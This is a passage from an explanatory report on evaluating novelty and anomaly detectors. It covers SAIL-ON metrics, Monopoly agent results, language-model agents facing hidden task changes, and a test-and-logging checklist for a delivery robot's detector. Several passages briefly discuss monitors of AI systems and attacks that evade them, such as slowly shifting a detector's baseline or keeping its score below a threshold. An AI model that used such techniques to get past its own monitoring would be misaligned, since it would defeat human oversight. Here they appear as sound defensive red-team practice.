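The measures have to be read together. If every trial contains a novelty, an agent that ignores the game and always raises an alarm at the end gets a perfect score on the first and third measures, and only its delay reveals the problem. Leaving missed novelties out of the delay also gives a misleadingly good delay score to an agent that detects a few obvious changes quickly and misses everything else.

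The other measures compare the agent with a baseline agent that has no means of handling novelty. One divides the agent's performance after the novelty by the baseline's performance before it. Another divides the agent's performance after the novelty by the sum of both agents' performance after it. If the agent wins 60% of games after the novelty, and the baseline wins 75% before and 20% after, the scores are 0.8 and 0.75. A weaker baseline would raise both scores.

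### Results from Monopoly

*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the evaluators' simulator for Monopoly, a game in which players buy properties and charge each other rent. One possible novelty gives Boardwalk, one of two dark blue properties, its own colour. A player normally has to own every property of a colour before building on any of them, so the owner of Boardwalk can now build without buying the other blue property. If both properties change to the same new colour instead, the game hardly changes. Under SAIL-ON's definition, an agent that reported this harmless recolouring would have detected a novelty correctly, but the delivery robot's owner would count a stop for a harmless change as a false alarm.

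Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report one team's results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. Their agent records what it expects, such as each property's rent and how often each number comes up on the dice. It reports a novelty when the game departs from that record, then uses the new values to choose its moves. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games and added one novelty partway through each trial. Attribute novelties change a value such as the rent, class novelties add new kinds of object or action, and representation novelties rearrange the board or its colour groups. The best competitor in each column may be a different team.

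| Novelty | Correctly detected trials | Best competitor | Games won | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
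| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected changed values well and could read many of them directly from the game. It missed more than half of the class novelties, even though the state of a board game is far easier to determine than the state of a street seen through a camera.

Some of the lower scores may be mostly luck. If the novelty arrived halfway through a trial, an agent that raised an alarm at random in 1% of games would be correct in about 24% of trials. Judging by the unrounded percentages, each row also probably covers only 25 to 31 trials, too few to distinguish a score of 40% from one of 48%.

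Detecting novelties and winning games were only loosely related. With hard class novelties, the agent detected twice as many as any competitor but won 29% of its games, while one competitor won 43%. With hard representation novelties, it detected only 32% but won 82% of its games, more than it had won before any change. Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the whole programme, in which some agents coped well because their approach didn't depend on the details that had changed, and identifying the type of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt. A robot's maker might similarly gain more from a fallback that works in many conditions than from a better detector. This lesson has limits, though, because losing at Monopoly harms nobody, while a robot with altered weights needs a correct diagnosis.

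A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), adds logical rules to this approach. For example, the agent reports a novelty if an action fails when all its known conditions are met, or succeeds when one of them isn't. The paper reports high detection rates in a third-party evaluation.

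SAIL-ON also included a military scenario, described in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), in which an agent scored 1 for completing the mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 for detecting the novelty and understanding it well enough to justify calling the mission off. A delivery robot's test needs a similar middle score, because a robot that stops safely at a flood has neither failed nor delivered the food.

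### What followed SAIL-ON

Researchers have continued to build tests with hidden changes. *NovPhy* (2023) tests physical reasoning by introducing such changes in a simulator based on Angry Birds. Holder and colleagues report that people still handled these changes better than AI agents did.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Its program takes a successful solution, finds an assumption behind it, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and makes that assumption false without telling the model. The program keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails and an adapted one works. Across seven models, the average success rate fell from 84% to 53% on one set of tasks and from 56% to 40% on another. The models often found evidence of the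 change but failed to work out its cause or revise their approach.

The robot's maker can apply both checks to staged events. Each event should cause a failure when the detector is off, because otherwise catching it doesn't show that the detector helps. There should also be a safe response that the robot could carry out in time.

Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with the change stated in the instructions, which helps to separate failures of detection from failures of response. Suppose the robot ends 99% of ordinary trips safely but only 60% of trips with a staged event, and that the 60% rises to 85% when an operator tells the robot about the event at the start. The operator's warning recovers 25 of the 39 percentage points lost to the event, or 64%. The robot lost those 25 points by detecting or diagnosing the event badly, so a better detector could reduce that loss. Recovering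 the remaining 14 points would require a better fallback.

GPT-5.5 was one of the seven models in this test, but it also created the changes, and the researchers kept only those it had overcome at least once. Its scores may therefore be higher than they would be on changes from another source.

### Errors that make a detector look better than it is

SAIL-ON was designed to prevent developers from tuning a detector on the events that will later test it. The image detectors in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* illustrate the problem, since they improved only on the sets used to tune them. Leaving some events out of training partly solves this. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes a detector of attacks on groups of cooperating AI programs and tests it on four types of attack absent from its training. The detector caught 61.8% on average, while two others caught 19.3% and 3.1%. But its developers chose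 the four types, and one consisted of familiar attacks with new wording, so an outsider's attacks could well be harder to catch.

It is easy to mix past and future data by accident. If a maker randomly assigns 80% of the robot's images to training and the rest to testing, 96% of test images will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Training on these near-copies can make the detector look better than it is. The maker should instead split the data by date, for example by training on images from January to June, setting the threshold in July and testing from August. Every average used to rescale the scores must also come from before the test period. Mixing past and future data can also make a method look worse than it is. This may have happened to the drift test in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, because its reference data included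 some from after the change.

A detector that catches crude attacks may miss careful ones. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* found that evaluations of these detectors neglected attackers who try to evade them. Shan and colleagues did better by letting attackers adapt to their defence against stolen networks. The delivery robot's maker should give an independent tester the detector's design, its threshold and a live display of its score, and ask for attacks that keep the score below the threshold. The test should include the attack that slowly raises the robot's baseline.

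The last error is to test the detector without testing the recovery it starts. According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors for learned systems stop at the warning and don't investigate what the machine should do next. Most of the monitors in *RESCUE* scored well, but none reliably saved anything. A full test continues until the robot is back in service. It should include alarms at awkward moments, such as halfway across a road, and cases in which the obvious repair is wrong, such as when a broken camera produces images that look like bad weather.

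### A checklist for the reviewer

Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers check a network before deployment, using data that its developers did not have during training. The same should apply to its detector. Before approving one, a reviewer should ask:

- Does each event on the list have a deadline for the alarm, a first response and a repair?
- Did the maker fix the threshold, the length of the test and the number of failures allowed before the test began?
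- Did the normal trial cover at least 90 working days, in the seasons, streets and hours in which the robot will work?
- Did the event trial include at least 59 varied events, with results for each kind and late alarms counted as misses?
- Did people outside the design team choose some of the events and keep them secret?
- Did a tester who knew the detector's design try to evade it?
- Did the maker test the fallback, the diagnosis, the repair and the return to service along with the alarm?
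- Did the detector run on the robot's own computer, fast enough to meet its deadlines?

After deployment, the maker needs records that can reveal misses as well as false alarms. Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording all images and sensor readings for later labelling. At ten images a second, that is 360,000 images per robot per day, so a maker with limited storage may have to select. At a minimum, the log should contain:

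- the score, threshold, time, place and software version for every window, and the hash of the weights;
- sensor data from before and after each alarm, including the whole likely detection delay;
- a random sample of ordinary windows for people to check, since a log of alarms alone can't reveal a miss;
- each handover, its cause once somebody has established it, the repair, and the time until the robot returned to work;
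- collisions, complaints and operator interventions that had no alarm before them;
- any breach of the conditions under which the maker showed the robot to be safe, which Hodge and colleagues also want the machine to record.

The maker should retest the detector:

- after any change to the network's weights, the detector, its threshold, the sensors or the fallback. Replaying recorded days can check for new false alarms overnight, but a shorter live trial should follow because the changed robot may drive differently;
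- before the robot starts work in a new district or a season that the trial did not cover;
- after any confirmed miss, with that event and variations of it added to the test;
- when false alarms become too frequent. At the target rate, a robot averages three in 90 working days, and seven or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time;
- on a fixed date even if nothing seems wrong, because gradual drift can weaken a detector without causing an alarm.
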